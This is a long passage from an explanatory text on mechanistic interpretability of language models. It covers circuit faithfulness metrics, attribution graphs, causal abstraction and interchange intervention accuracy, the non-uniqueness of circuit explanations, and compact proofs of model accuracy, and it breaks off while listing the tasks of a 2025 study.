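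| Name-mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover heads | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover heads | Raise the logit of "Mary" if the name movers are switched off |

Together the heads discard the repeated name and output the other one. The evidence is strongest for the three name movers. On average, 59% of their attention goes to the correct name. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending only to a given name, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

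The four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small pass on both which name was repeated and where it first occurred. Because the position matters more, much of the instruction is closer to "avoid the fourth word" than to "avoid John".

The circuit leaves out the network's feed-forward layers. Switching off any one of them except the first did little damage, but switching off all of them left GPT-2 small unable to do the task. The circuit also describes only that model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly affected its answer attended to neither name.

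### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ran it alone, replacing the output of every other head with an average value. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference with only circuit $C$ intact, and $F(M)$ the average for the full model. They measured faithfulness by the gap

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46.$$

The full model's average is 3.56, so the circuit alone achieved 87% of it.

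A faithful circuit can still omit much of what the network uses. Suppose a network has two identical routes to the answer and needs only one. A circuit with just one route is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that route from both the circuit and the network, the circuit fails while the network still answers correctly. Completeness requires the circuit and the network to behave alike whichever set $K$ of the circuit's heads we remove from both, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ must be small for every $K$.

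Nobody can check every set, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads. When they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the network's whole preference for "Mary". These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, so it was hard to tell what the circuit was missing.

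Minimality requires every head in the circuit to contribute. For each head, the researchers looked for a case in which removing it changed the logit difference, usually after removing other heads of its class. They found one for every head, though for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but it was much easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. By faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would have looked better, even though it was missing at least ten heads.

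### What the score depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices a researcher has to make when ablating (removing) parts of a network. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made all the same choices. They found that apparently minor changes in procedure could change a circuit's score considerably.

Researchers must choose what to put in place of the activation they remove. Suppose a head's output is 3 on sentences without a repeated name and 5 on sentences with one. When a name is repeated, setting the output to zero removes all 5, including a constant 3 that later parts of the network may rely on for every kind of sentence. Setting it to its average on sentences without a repeated name removes only the 2 that depend on the repetition. A researcher who uses zeros may therefore overestimate how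 much the head matters to choosing a name, because much of the damage could come from losing the constant 3.

Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages from sentences with three different names. Averages over the original prompts would still have carried the information that some name was repeated. A third option, resampling, uses the activation from another single prompt instead of an average.

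Researchers also have to choose between removing nodes and removing edges. Wang and colleagues described their circuit by the connections between heads, but they scored it by keeping whole heads, which could still send their output along every connection, including those outside the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that keeping all the outgoing connections of the selected parts raised a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections.

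The rest of the network can also compensate for the ablation. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. In other work that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. For example, if a head adds 2 to the logit difference and its backups add 1.4 when it is removed, the difference falls by only 0.6.

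With the name movers ablated, GPT-2 small would usually still have chosen "Mary", so by List and Menzies's test their activity was usually not a difference-making cause of that choice. Path patching can still detect that these heads directly raise the logit of "Mary", because it doesn't let the backup heads respond. Someone who thinks causes produce their effects will therefore trust path patching here, rather than the ablation result that matters on the difference-making view.

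Components that push against the right answer can also make faithfulness scores misleading. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) measures faithfulness as a ratio, so that a perfect circuit scores 1. Among its circuits for sentences that mislead the reader partway through, one scored 0.07 and another scored 3.48. The second circuit's output favoured one reading more than three times as strongly as the full model's did, probably because the circuit lacked components that favour the other reading. A circuit that scores near 1 could therefore contain two errors that cancel out.

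The 87% figure therefore depends on how the 26 heads were tested as well as on the heads themselves. The test used prompts from fifteen templates, kept whole heads, and set the others to averages from sentences with three names. Miller and colleagues go further and argue that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

### Automated searches

Wang and colleagues had to inspect a lot by hand to find their circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a program that patches the connections in a network one by one and discards those that have little effect. ACDC recovered most of several circuits that people had already found.

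This is slow, because each connection needs its own run of the network. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which show how quickly the output changes as each activation changes. If $a$ is the clean activation and $a'$ the corrupted one, the estimated change in the logit difference is

$$\Delta D \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial a}.$$

The estimate can be badly wrong when $D$ does not change linearly with the activation. Suppose $D$ rises by 1 as an activation goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. Replacing a clean activation of 3 with a corrupted one of 0 lowers $D$ by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope from 3 to 0. That average is $1/3$, and multiplying it by the change in activation gives the correct effect, $-3 \times 1/3 = -1$.

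*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares these techniques on the same tasks. It scores each method by its faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. Makou and colleagues report that a version of integrated gradients applied to connections performs best on it on average. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which entrants did particularly well when they combined several methods or filtered out components whose contribution was unstable.

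All these methods need a number that measures the behaviour, and the gap between a right and a wrong name is an unusually convenient one. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, the tendency of a later estimate to shift towards an earlier figure. The researchers had to choose a measure and check that it followed the behaviour before they could look for a circuit. A study of a choice like Ana's would have to start the same way, because neither drink is the correct answer.

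Automation also lets researchers repeat a search many times and compare the results. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on five models that had to copy a sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the next item should be D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to frequent text tokens, and added a mixed condition. They ran three searches per model in each of the five conditions, which produced 75 circuits.

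The circuits for rare and frequent text tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But a circuit from one frequency band generally worked on the others, and so did activations swapped between bands. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches within one band produced different circuits.

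To check that their tests could detect a difference, the researchers trained small networks to copy after one cue and give a memorised answer after another. The two rules relied on different components in these networks, and the tests detected the difference. So the earlier result probably means that one computation handles both rare and frequent text tokens, at least at the level of heads and feed-forward parts.

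Each model performed the copying task in one way, as far as the tests showed, but the program found several subsets of its connections that were enough to reproduce the result. This resembles multiple realisation in Putnam's sense but isn't a case of it. If two laboratories publish different circuits for one behaviour, that alone doesn't show that the behaviour has two mechanisms.

### A circuit for an average prompt

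Wang and colleagues averaged all their scores over prompts, so the claim that the 26 heads determine the name is about a type of prompt.

A circuit found by averaging over prompts can include more components than the network uses on any one prompt. Suppose a network relies entirely on head A for half of the prompts and entirely on head B for the rest. Patching each head has an average effect of 0.5, so both belong in the task circuit, even though no single answer depends on both. Removing A would leave half of the answers unchanged, but somebody who knows only the task circuit can't tell which half.

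Something similar seems to happen in the name task. According to Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fall into recurring "prompt families". Some of the variation between circuits may therefore reflect real differences between sentence templates, unlike the variation between rare and frequent text tokens in the copying task.

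### Attribution graphs

Researchers can build an attribution graph to explain a model's answer to a single prompt. The graph maps how the network's features influenced that answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), building on circuits from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda's *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*.

Researchers first train a replacement model, in which millions of learned features replace the neurons in the feed-forward parts. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the feed-forward output at that layer and later ones. The replacement model is trained to match the original outputs with few features active at a time, because researchers can often name a feature that is active only occasionally.

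For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next text token as the original on only 50% of prompts. The researchers had left out prompts where the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, so matching it was harder than it would be on ordinary text.

For a given prompt, they then add error terms to the replacement, equal to the difference between the imitated outputs and the real ones. They also freeze the attention patterns, so that each head attends to exactly what it attended to in the original run, and the scaling factors that keep the network's activations in range. These corrections guarantee that the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models reach the output by the same steps.

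With these parts fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to feature $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, then the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

and the total input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a feature for Dallas has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for Texas. It contributes 2. If other features contribute 1.5 and an error term contributes 0.5, then Dallas supplies half of the input to the Texas feature, and an eighth of it remains unexplained.

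Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes those with little influence on the output. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes usually remain, and the researchers group similar ones by hand.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces circuits through a model's own neurons instead, which makes the imitation unnecessary.

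Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information a head moved from one word to another, but not why the head attended to that word. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing what the name movers attend to. An attribution graph for the Mary and John prompt could therefore show "Mary" reaching the output but omit the step that turned attention away from "John", which is most of what we would want to know about the choice.

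### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph showed two routes to this answer. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". The other was a direct link the model had learned between Dallas and Austin.

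The graph describes the corrected replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave answers that were not capitals.

They also replaced the Texas features with features that represent California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This resembles activation patching, except that the researchers swapped a group of features with a recognisable meaning instead of a whole head. The result is good evidence that the intermediate step affected the answer, because a direct link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced the capital of California.

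Such checks are not fully independent of the graph. When Lindsey and colleagues intervene, they hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer have to agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

They also estimate that the graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". The published cases come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small part of what the model did. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a more automated search, in which a language model rated how interesting 1,000 graphs were, and the researchers reviewed the ten rated highest and found two interesting. Nobody reviewed the other 990, so the overall success rate is unknown, but the result suggests that a graph picked at random will often teach us little.

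### Why a graph describes one run

The Dallas graph depends on the activations, attention patterns and error terms from a single run. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" changes all of them, so the researchers have to build a new graph. They compare the corrected replacement to a tangent, which matches a curve at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere.

The graph therefore belongs in the same cell of the table as the burst of firing in Ana's brain at 9:02. The Texas feature is a type, but the graph describes only its role in producing this "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs", meaning that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts.

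Their study of rhyme shows why the caution is necessary. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, and suppressing them changed what it wrote, which looks like planning. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the replacement model may have lacked the right features, or Claude may not have planned.

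Part of each weight $w_{s \to t}$ comes from connections that stay the same from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read a general circuit directly from these fixed weights but ran into interference, since features that are never active together can still have large weights between them. The connections made more sense when the researchers weighted them by how often, and how strongly, the features were active together across many texts, which again means averaging over prompts.

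### General circuits from many graphs

Anthropic has open-sourced its tools for making attribution graphs, and researchers now combine graphs from many prompts. Some of this work is mainly meant to save labour. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups related features automatically, and *ADAG* (2026) generates descriptions of circuits across sets of questions, including ones like the Dallas question.

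Combining graphs also shows how much they vary. Lindsey and colleagues had already seen this variation when they asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the shared part of the circuit, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to survive pruning in all three graphs.

*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) calculates how much each feature's activation varies across many rewordings of one question. It calls features with steady activations the "core" and those that fluctuate "variant", and interprets the core as supporting stable reasoning. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces how a model comes to represent concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, using graphs from 100 prompts for each concept. The outer parts of the graphs differed from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted how strongly the model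 represented the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

That ratio is less impressive if random features are rare. If a random feature appeared in 1% of the graphs, a core feature would appear in only 6% to 21% of them. A circuit made of such features could describe the concept well in general and still leave out most of what happened on a typical prompt.

The method of combination also affects which features count as general. *Circuit-Diff* (September 2026) varies the wording of a fact over $m$ prompts and gives feature $i$ a score $\Phi_i(p)$ on each prompt $p$. It then combines the scores as

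$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p} \Phi_i(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

with $\rho = 1/2$ to favour features that recur and $\rho = 2$ to favour features that are strong on any one wording. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four wordings, and another scores 4 on the first and 0 on the rest. With $\rho = 1/2$ the combined scores are 1 and 0.25, so the steady feature ranks higher. With $\rho = 2$ they are 1 and 2, and the order reverses.

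*Circuit-Diff* also discards any feature that moves in one direction on some wordings and in the opposite direction on others. This is sensible when the aim is to learn how a model generally stores a fact, but a discarded feature may have determined the answer on a particular prompt. Similarly, a stranger's complaint about cold tea may have determined what Ana ordered on Tuesday, even though the same complaint might have put her off the café altogether on another day.

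## When a circuit description is accurate enough to predict from

A circuit is the set of parts of a network that produce a behaviour. To predict what the network will do on a new input, we also need to know what those parts compute. For example, we can predict how a network will complete a new sentence if we know that the circuit's 26 heads find the repeated name and output the other one, but not if we know only that those heads matter. Causal abstraction is a way to test such descriptions. Researchers write the description as a simple causal model, make matching changes to the causal model and the network, and check whether both respond in the same way.

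### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) explains the test with an imaginary network that adds three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Suppose the network gives the right answer for all 1,000 inputs, from (0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9). We still can't tell from its outputs whether it computes $S = a + b$ first and then adds $c$, because a network that started with $b + c$, or that had memorised all 1,000 answers, would produce the same outputs.

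We tell these possibilities apart by changing the intermediate step. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the simple model, $S$ is 9 for the source. We put that 9 into the base calculation, leave $c$ at 3, and get $9 + 3 = 12$.

We suspect that the activations at some location $L$ in the network carry $S$. To test this, we save the activations at $L$ while the network processes the source, copy them into $L$ while it processes the base, and check whether the answer is 12. This is activation patching with a specific prediction. The answer would stay at 6 if $L$ had no effect, and would be 9 if $L$ carried only $a$.

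This swap alone doesn't show that $L$ carries $a + b$. If $L$ carried $b + c$, the source would supply 11 and the network would still answer 12, since $1 + 11 = 12$. Using (4, 5, 7) as the source distinguishes the two hypotheses, because the network should answer 12 if $L$ carries $a + b$ and 13 if it carries $b + c$.

Write $x$ for the base and $x'$ for the source. Let $C_{S \leftarrow x'}(x)$ be the simple model's answer after the swap and $N_{L \leftarrow x'}(x)$ the network's. The description passes if

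$$N_{L \leftarrow x'}(x) = C_{S \leftarrow x'}(x)$$

for every base and every source, which makes a million pairs. If the location that carries $c$ passes a similar test, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network.

The general definition uses a map $\tau$ that translates states of the detailed system $\mathcal{L}$ into states of the simple model $\mathcal{H}$. For every input $x$ and every permitted change $I \leftarrow i$,

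$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}(\tau(x)).$$

In other words, changing the network and then translating the result into the simple model's terms gives the same answer as translating first and then changing the simple model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory, which also covers swaps that use values from a run that already contains a swap.

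Many inputs make $S$ equal to 9, such as those that begin (4, 5) or (9, 0), and they may produce different activations at $L$. To pass the test, the network must give the same answer whichever input supplied the 9. Total cholesterol would fail this test because its effect depended on how much of it was LDL.

### A score of 92 out of 100

Real networks seldom pass every swap, so researchers report the share that match. If $P$ is the set of pairs they tested, the interchange intervention accuracy is

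$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(x,\,x') \in P} \mathbf{1}\left[N_{L \leftarrow x'}(x) = C_{S \leftarrow x'}(x)\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

If 92 of 100 randomly chosen swaps match, we can expect most new swaps chosen the same way to match too. With only 100 trials, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 85% to 96%.

The score measures how often the simple model predicts the network's answer after a swap, not how often it predicts ordinary answers. A swap creates a combination of activations that may never occur in an ordinary run. The network here adds correctly on all 1,000 inputs, so the simple model predicts every ordinary answer even though it gets 8 swaps in 100 wrong.

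Where the misses fall also matters. If 40 of the 1,000 inputs spoil every swap they take part in and all the other swaps match, the score would be $0.96^2 \approx 0.92$, and the description would be perfect on the remaining 960 inputs. But the misses might instead all occur when the source has an $S$ of 15 or more, as about 10 sources in 100 do. The description would then fail on eight of those ten, and anyone who relied on it for large sums would usually be wrong.

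Geiger, Lu and colleagues looked for this kind of pattern in a real network, the language model BERT, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They swapped activations between every pair of 1,000 examples, then searched for the largest group in which every swap matched. On that group, the simple model is an exact abstraction, even if swaps fail on other examples. The groups were much smaller in a network that did the task badly.

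A score should also be compared with a baseline. On a question with two equally common answers, a location with no effect on the output can score about 50%, because half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged.

### Finding the subspace that carries S

So far we have assumed that some set of neurons carries $S$ and nothing else. Often none does. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false. Its two hidden neurons each mix the two inputs, as if someone had rotated them by 20 degrees:

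$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q.$$

The network answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are true.

Suppose we guess that $h_1$ carries $p$. We take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, so swapping $p$ should change the output to "true". But copying $h_1$ from the source gives $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, and the network still outputs "false". If we first rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly $p$ and $q$. Swapping the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives $0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88$ and the output "true".

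Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically. If $R$ is the rotation, $h_x$ the activations on the base and $h_{x'}$ those on the source, the patched activations are

$$h' = R^{-1}\left(P_0 R h_x + P_S R h_{x'}\right).$$

Here $P_S$ keeps only the coordinates assigned to $S$, which come from the source, and $P_0$ keeps the others, which come from the base. The program starts with an arbitrary $R$, makes many swaps, and adjusts $R$ to bring the network's answers closer to the simple model's, leaving the network's weights fixed. For the adding network, one training example would be the base (1, 2, 3), the source (4, 5, 6) and the target 12.

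Researchers still have to choose a layer and how many coordinates $S$ may use. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns the number of coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how the method also sets aside a subspace for activity irrelevant to the behaviour.

In one experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network to take two pairs of items and answer "yes" if the items matched in both pairs or in neither. The simple model checks each pair and then compares the two results. In the network's first layer, the search found a rotation that scored 100%, while the best alignment with whole neurons scored 73%. In the third layer, the same search scored little better than chance.

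Even when a circuit description scores perfectly, it can be unclear what a variable contains. In BERT, researchers found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A second search then split that subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word, so BERT had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them.

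They also applied the search to networks with random weights that could not do the task. The score stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Given enough random structure, the search can find a way to steer the output that the network never learned to use.

### Four conditions for prediction

We forecast the network's answer to a new problem by running the simple model on that problem. A good score on swaps supports the forecast if four conditions hold.

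The new inputs should lie in the range the researchers tested. Swaps among digits from 0 to 9 give no direct evidence about $12 + 30 + 5$. The network might look up $S$ in a learned table of 100 digit pairs, which has no entry for 12 and 30. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a similar example of a child who can do the pairs-of-pairs task with shapes and faces. If she has learned the general rule, she should also manage with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, our description of what she had learned was too broad.

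The rest of the network must not alter the effect of the variables that the description names. Suppose the adding network also reads words, and some head that was inactive in every test makes it subtract $c$ when a problem mentions a discount. $S$ would still be correct, but $S + c$ would be the wrong prediction. If $r$ is the state of everything the description leaves out, we need

$$\Pr(\text{answer} \mid S, c, r) = \Pr(\text{answer} \mid S, c)$$

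for every $r$ that may occur. Ana's intention had to meet the same condition before we could ignore which realiser she had. Testing many swaps checks it only for the states that arose during the tests.

A circuit description must cover the network's failures as well as its successes. Geiger, Lu and colleagues tested only examples that BERT had labelled correctly, and BERT was right about 88% of the time. Their full simple model always gives the correct label, so it can't predict BERT's answer on any of the other 12%. Someone who knew nothing about BERT's internals could predict equally well by assuming that BERT is always right.

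We can predict better than this if we use an internal description to inspect the new run. If $L$ carries 4 when the input is (1, 2, 3), we should expect the answer 7 instead of 6. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that Huang and colleagues (2025) used internal variables to predict behaviour on altered versions of a task.

Lastly, the mapping between activations and variables must be constrained enough to be informative. If the mapping is itself a complicated program, it may do the addition that we credit to the network. Two recent results show how serious this problem can be.

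### Thousands of explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough for them to check every possible circuit. It had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and it computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is true.

When every circuit was run on its own, with the rest of the network removed, 85 gave the right answer every time. On average, each of these had about 536 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that were consistent with its activations.

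They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm, so they could not use the score to determine which algorithm the network used, or where.

Larger networks made the problem worse. Increasing the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

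When several explanations fit the same tests, any of them may be adequate for prediction within the tested range, because they all give the same answers there, but they can disagree outside it. For example, the formulas $a + b - 2ab$ and $|a - b|$ both compute "exclusive or" when the inputs are 0 or 1. If both inputs are 0.5, the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 0. A forecaster who has tested only zeros and ones has no evidence about which formula to trust for other inputs.

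Méloux and colleagues consider the argument that an explanation need not be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. They mention a dispute about swaps in a subspace. Makelov and colleagues objected that these swaps can activate normally dormant pathways, and so misrepresent how the network works. Wu and colleagues answered, among other things, that explanations found by distributed alignment search still let us predict and control behaviour. Both groups can be right, because activating a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs can still reliably change the output.

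These were toy networks, and language models may have fewer equally good explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to show why.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result. Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations and similar linear maps. They asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function, and proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network for which five assumptions hold:

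1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The adding network shows roughly why. If every input produces different activations, those activations identify the input. A flexible enough map can use them to identify the base and the source, compute the expected answer, $9 + 3$, and insert activations that make the network output 12. Every swap would give the expected output, even if the network never computes $a + b$.

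Sutter and colleagues then tested how easily a computer can learn such maps. They used sentences like the Mary and John prompt and the Pythia family of language models. Their simple algorithm had one variable, representing which of the two people is giving something to the other. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached a score of 100% even on models with random weights, which had learned no English. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

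In the largest of these models, the score of linear maps rose as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. That makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring them. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

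In a further experiment, the flexible maps scored badly when the test sentences used different names from those in training. They had learned something about particular names, not a general rule for choosing between two people. The random networks had passed a test on new sentences with familiar names, so testing on held-back examples is not enough unless they are the kind of example researchers want to predict.

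### What the replies establish

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They connect it with Putnam and John Searle's older worry that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out any computation. In their view, a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction of the system under some reversible map. They are inclined to think this condition is also sufficient when we want to explain only one precisely defined behaviour.

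They even see something positive in the result. It shows how to control the network through concepts that people understand, and on Woodward's account, being able to say what would happen under such changes is central to causal explanation. But they point out that the necessary changes may be too complicated for anyone to carry out.

Prediction requires more. One circuit for the task with pairs of pairs stores whether the first pair matches and what the final answer is, but no part of it stores whether the second pair matches. A map can still calculate this from the two stored values. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. The algorithm that checks both pairs is therefore an abstraction of this circuit.

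Many people would deny that the circuit follows that algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition comes from an interest in new cases. If the circuit had a part that checked the second pair, and that part could also recognise arrows, we would expect correct answers about arrows. If only our map supplies the missing variable, we have no reason to expect them. We can predict from an algorithm only if its variables correspond to ones the system itself uses on new inputs.

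This may also justify linear maps, because later layers can easily use information stored linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable non-linearly. But researchers have found non-linear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences, so anyone who allows only linear maps may miss a real mechanism. The best defence of a linear description is therefore that it succeeds on new kinds of input, which researchers can test.

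### Observations, interventions and counterfactuals

Part of the trouble is that some claims go beyond what the experiments support. Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks using Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which separates observational, interventional and counterfactual questions. The table applies this hierarchy to the adding network.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains open |
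|---|---|---|
| Observational: the activations at $L$ reveal $a + b$ | A separate program can read $a + b$ from them | Whether the network uses this information |
| Interventional: swaps at $L$ change the answer as predicted 92% of the time | Swaps over many pairs of inputs | What a change would do on one particular run, or on a new kind of input |
| Counterfactual: the network answered 7 on this run but would have answered 6 if $L$ had carried 3 | The same run with that change and everything else specified | Whether the same is true of other runs |

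Joshi and colleagues describe a model that refuses harmful requests, whose activations may predict a refusal without causing it. If setting those activations to a chosen value makes refusals more common, the change works under the conditions tested, though perhaps not against new tricks for evading refusal. Someone investigating a single harmful answer, however, wants to know which change would have made the model refuse that request.

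They regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a question about one exact change to one run, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the new activations, as long as any random choices stay the same. The difficulty is specifying the change. "If $L$ had carried 3" could mean the activations that come from (1, 2) or those from (3, 0). We also have to decide whether to let later parts of the network respond, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small.

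In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods that supported them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The researchers judged this partly from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so the figure is better evidence about wording than about how many findings are false.

Interchange intervention accuracy averages the results of interventions on a particular set of input pairs, so it supports a forecast about another set of the same kind. To extend that forecast to different kinds of input, we need a reason to think that the mechanism carries over.

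### Proofs instead of samples

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set, including those nobody has run. The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to try all the inputs. That is easy with 1,000 sums but impossible with long texts. A compact proof uses knowledge of the mechanism to avoid checking each input separately.

Let $m(x)$ be the lead, in logits, that the known mechanism gives the right answer over its closest rival on input $x$. Let $\varepsilon(x)$ be a limit, proved from the network's weights, on how far everything else in the network could reduce that lead. If $m(x)$ is greater than $\varepsilon(x)$, the network must answer correctly. So for a set of inputs $X$,

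$$\text{accuracy} \geq \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\left[m(x) > \varepsilon(x)\right].$$

In the adding network, $S$ can take 19 values and $c$ can take 10. If we can prove that all the ways of producing the same $S$ have nearly the same effect, we need to check 190 cases instead of 1,000. Suppose the mechanism gives the right answer a lead of 3 when $S$ is below 15 and a lead of 1 otherwise, and the rest of the network can reduce the lead by at most 2. Since 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 15 or more, the proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 90%, though the network may be right every time.

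Gross and colleagues developed this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers that pick the largest number from a short list, and compared 102 ways of constructing the proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it gave tighter bounds.

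The main obstacle is that small errors add up. Suppose a description leaves out ten parts of the network, each of which could reduce the right answer's lead by 0.4. Their effects might largely cancel out on most inputs, but unless we know why, a proof has to allow for the worst case, a total reduction of 4. If the lead is only 3, the proof can't guarantee the right answer.

Later studies have extended the method to networks that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and other operations on finite groups. Each of these networks is trained for a single mathematical task and is much simpler than GPT-2 small.

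## Whether circuits predict behaviour on new inputs and in other networks

Nobody can list everything people will type into a language model, so a circuit description is more useful if it holds on inputs unlike the ones researchers tested. It is even more useful if it also holds for other networks, because companies keep retraining and replacing their models.

### Checking whether the model took its usual route

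Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict when a language model would answer altered prompts correctly. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, and gave it five tasks:

- choosing the name that occurs only once, as in the Mary and John sentence
- saying whether a price lies between two limits
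- naming the country that a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU
- obeying an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of the Harry Potter books.

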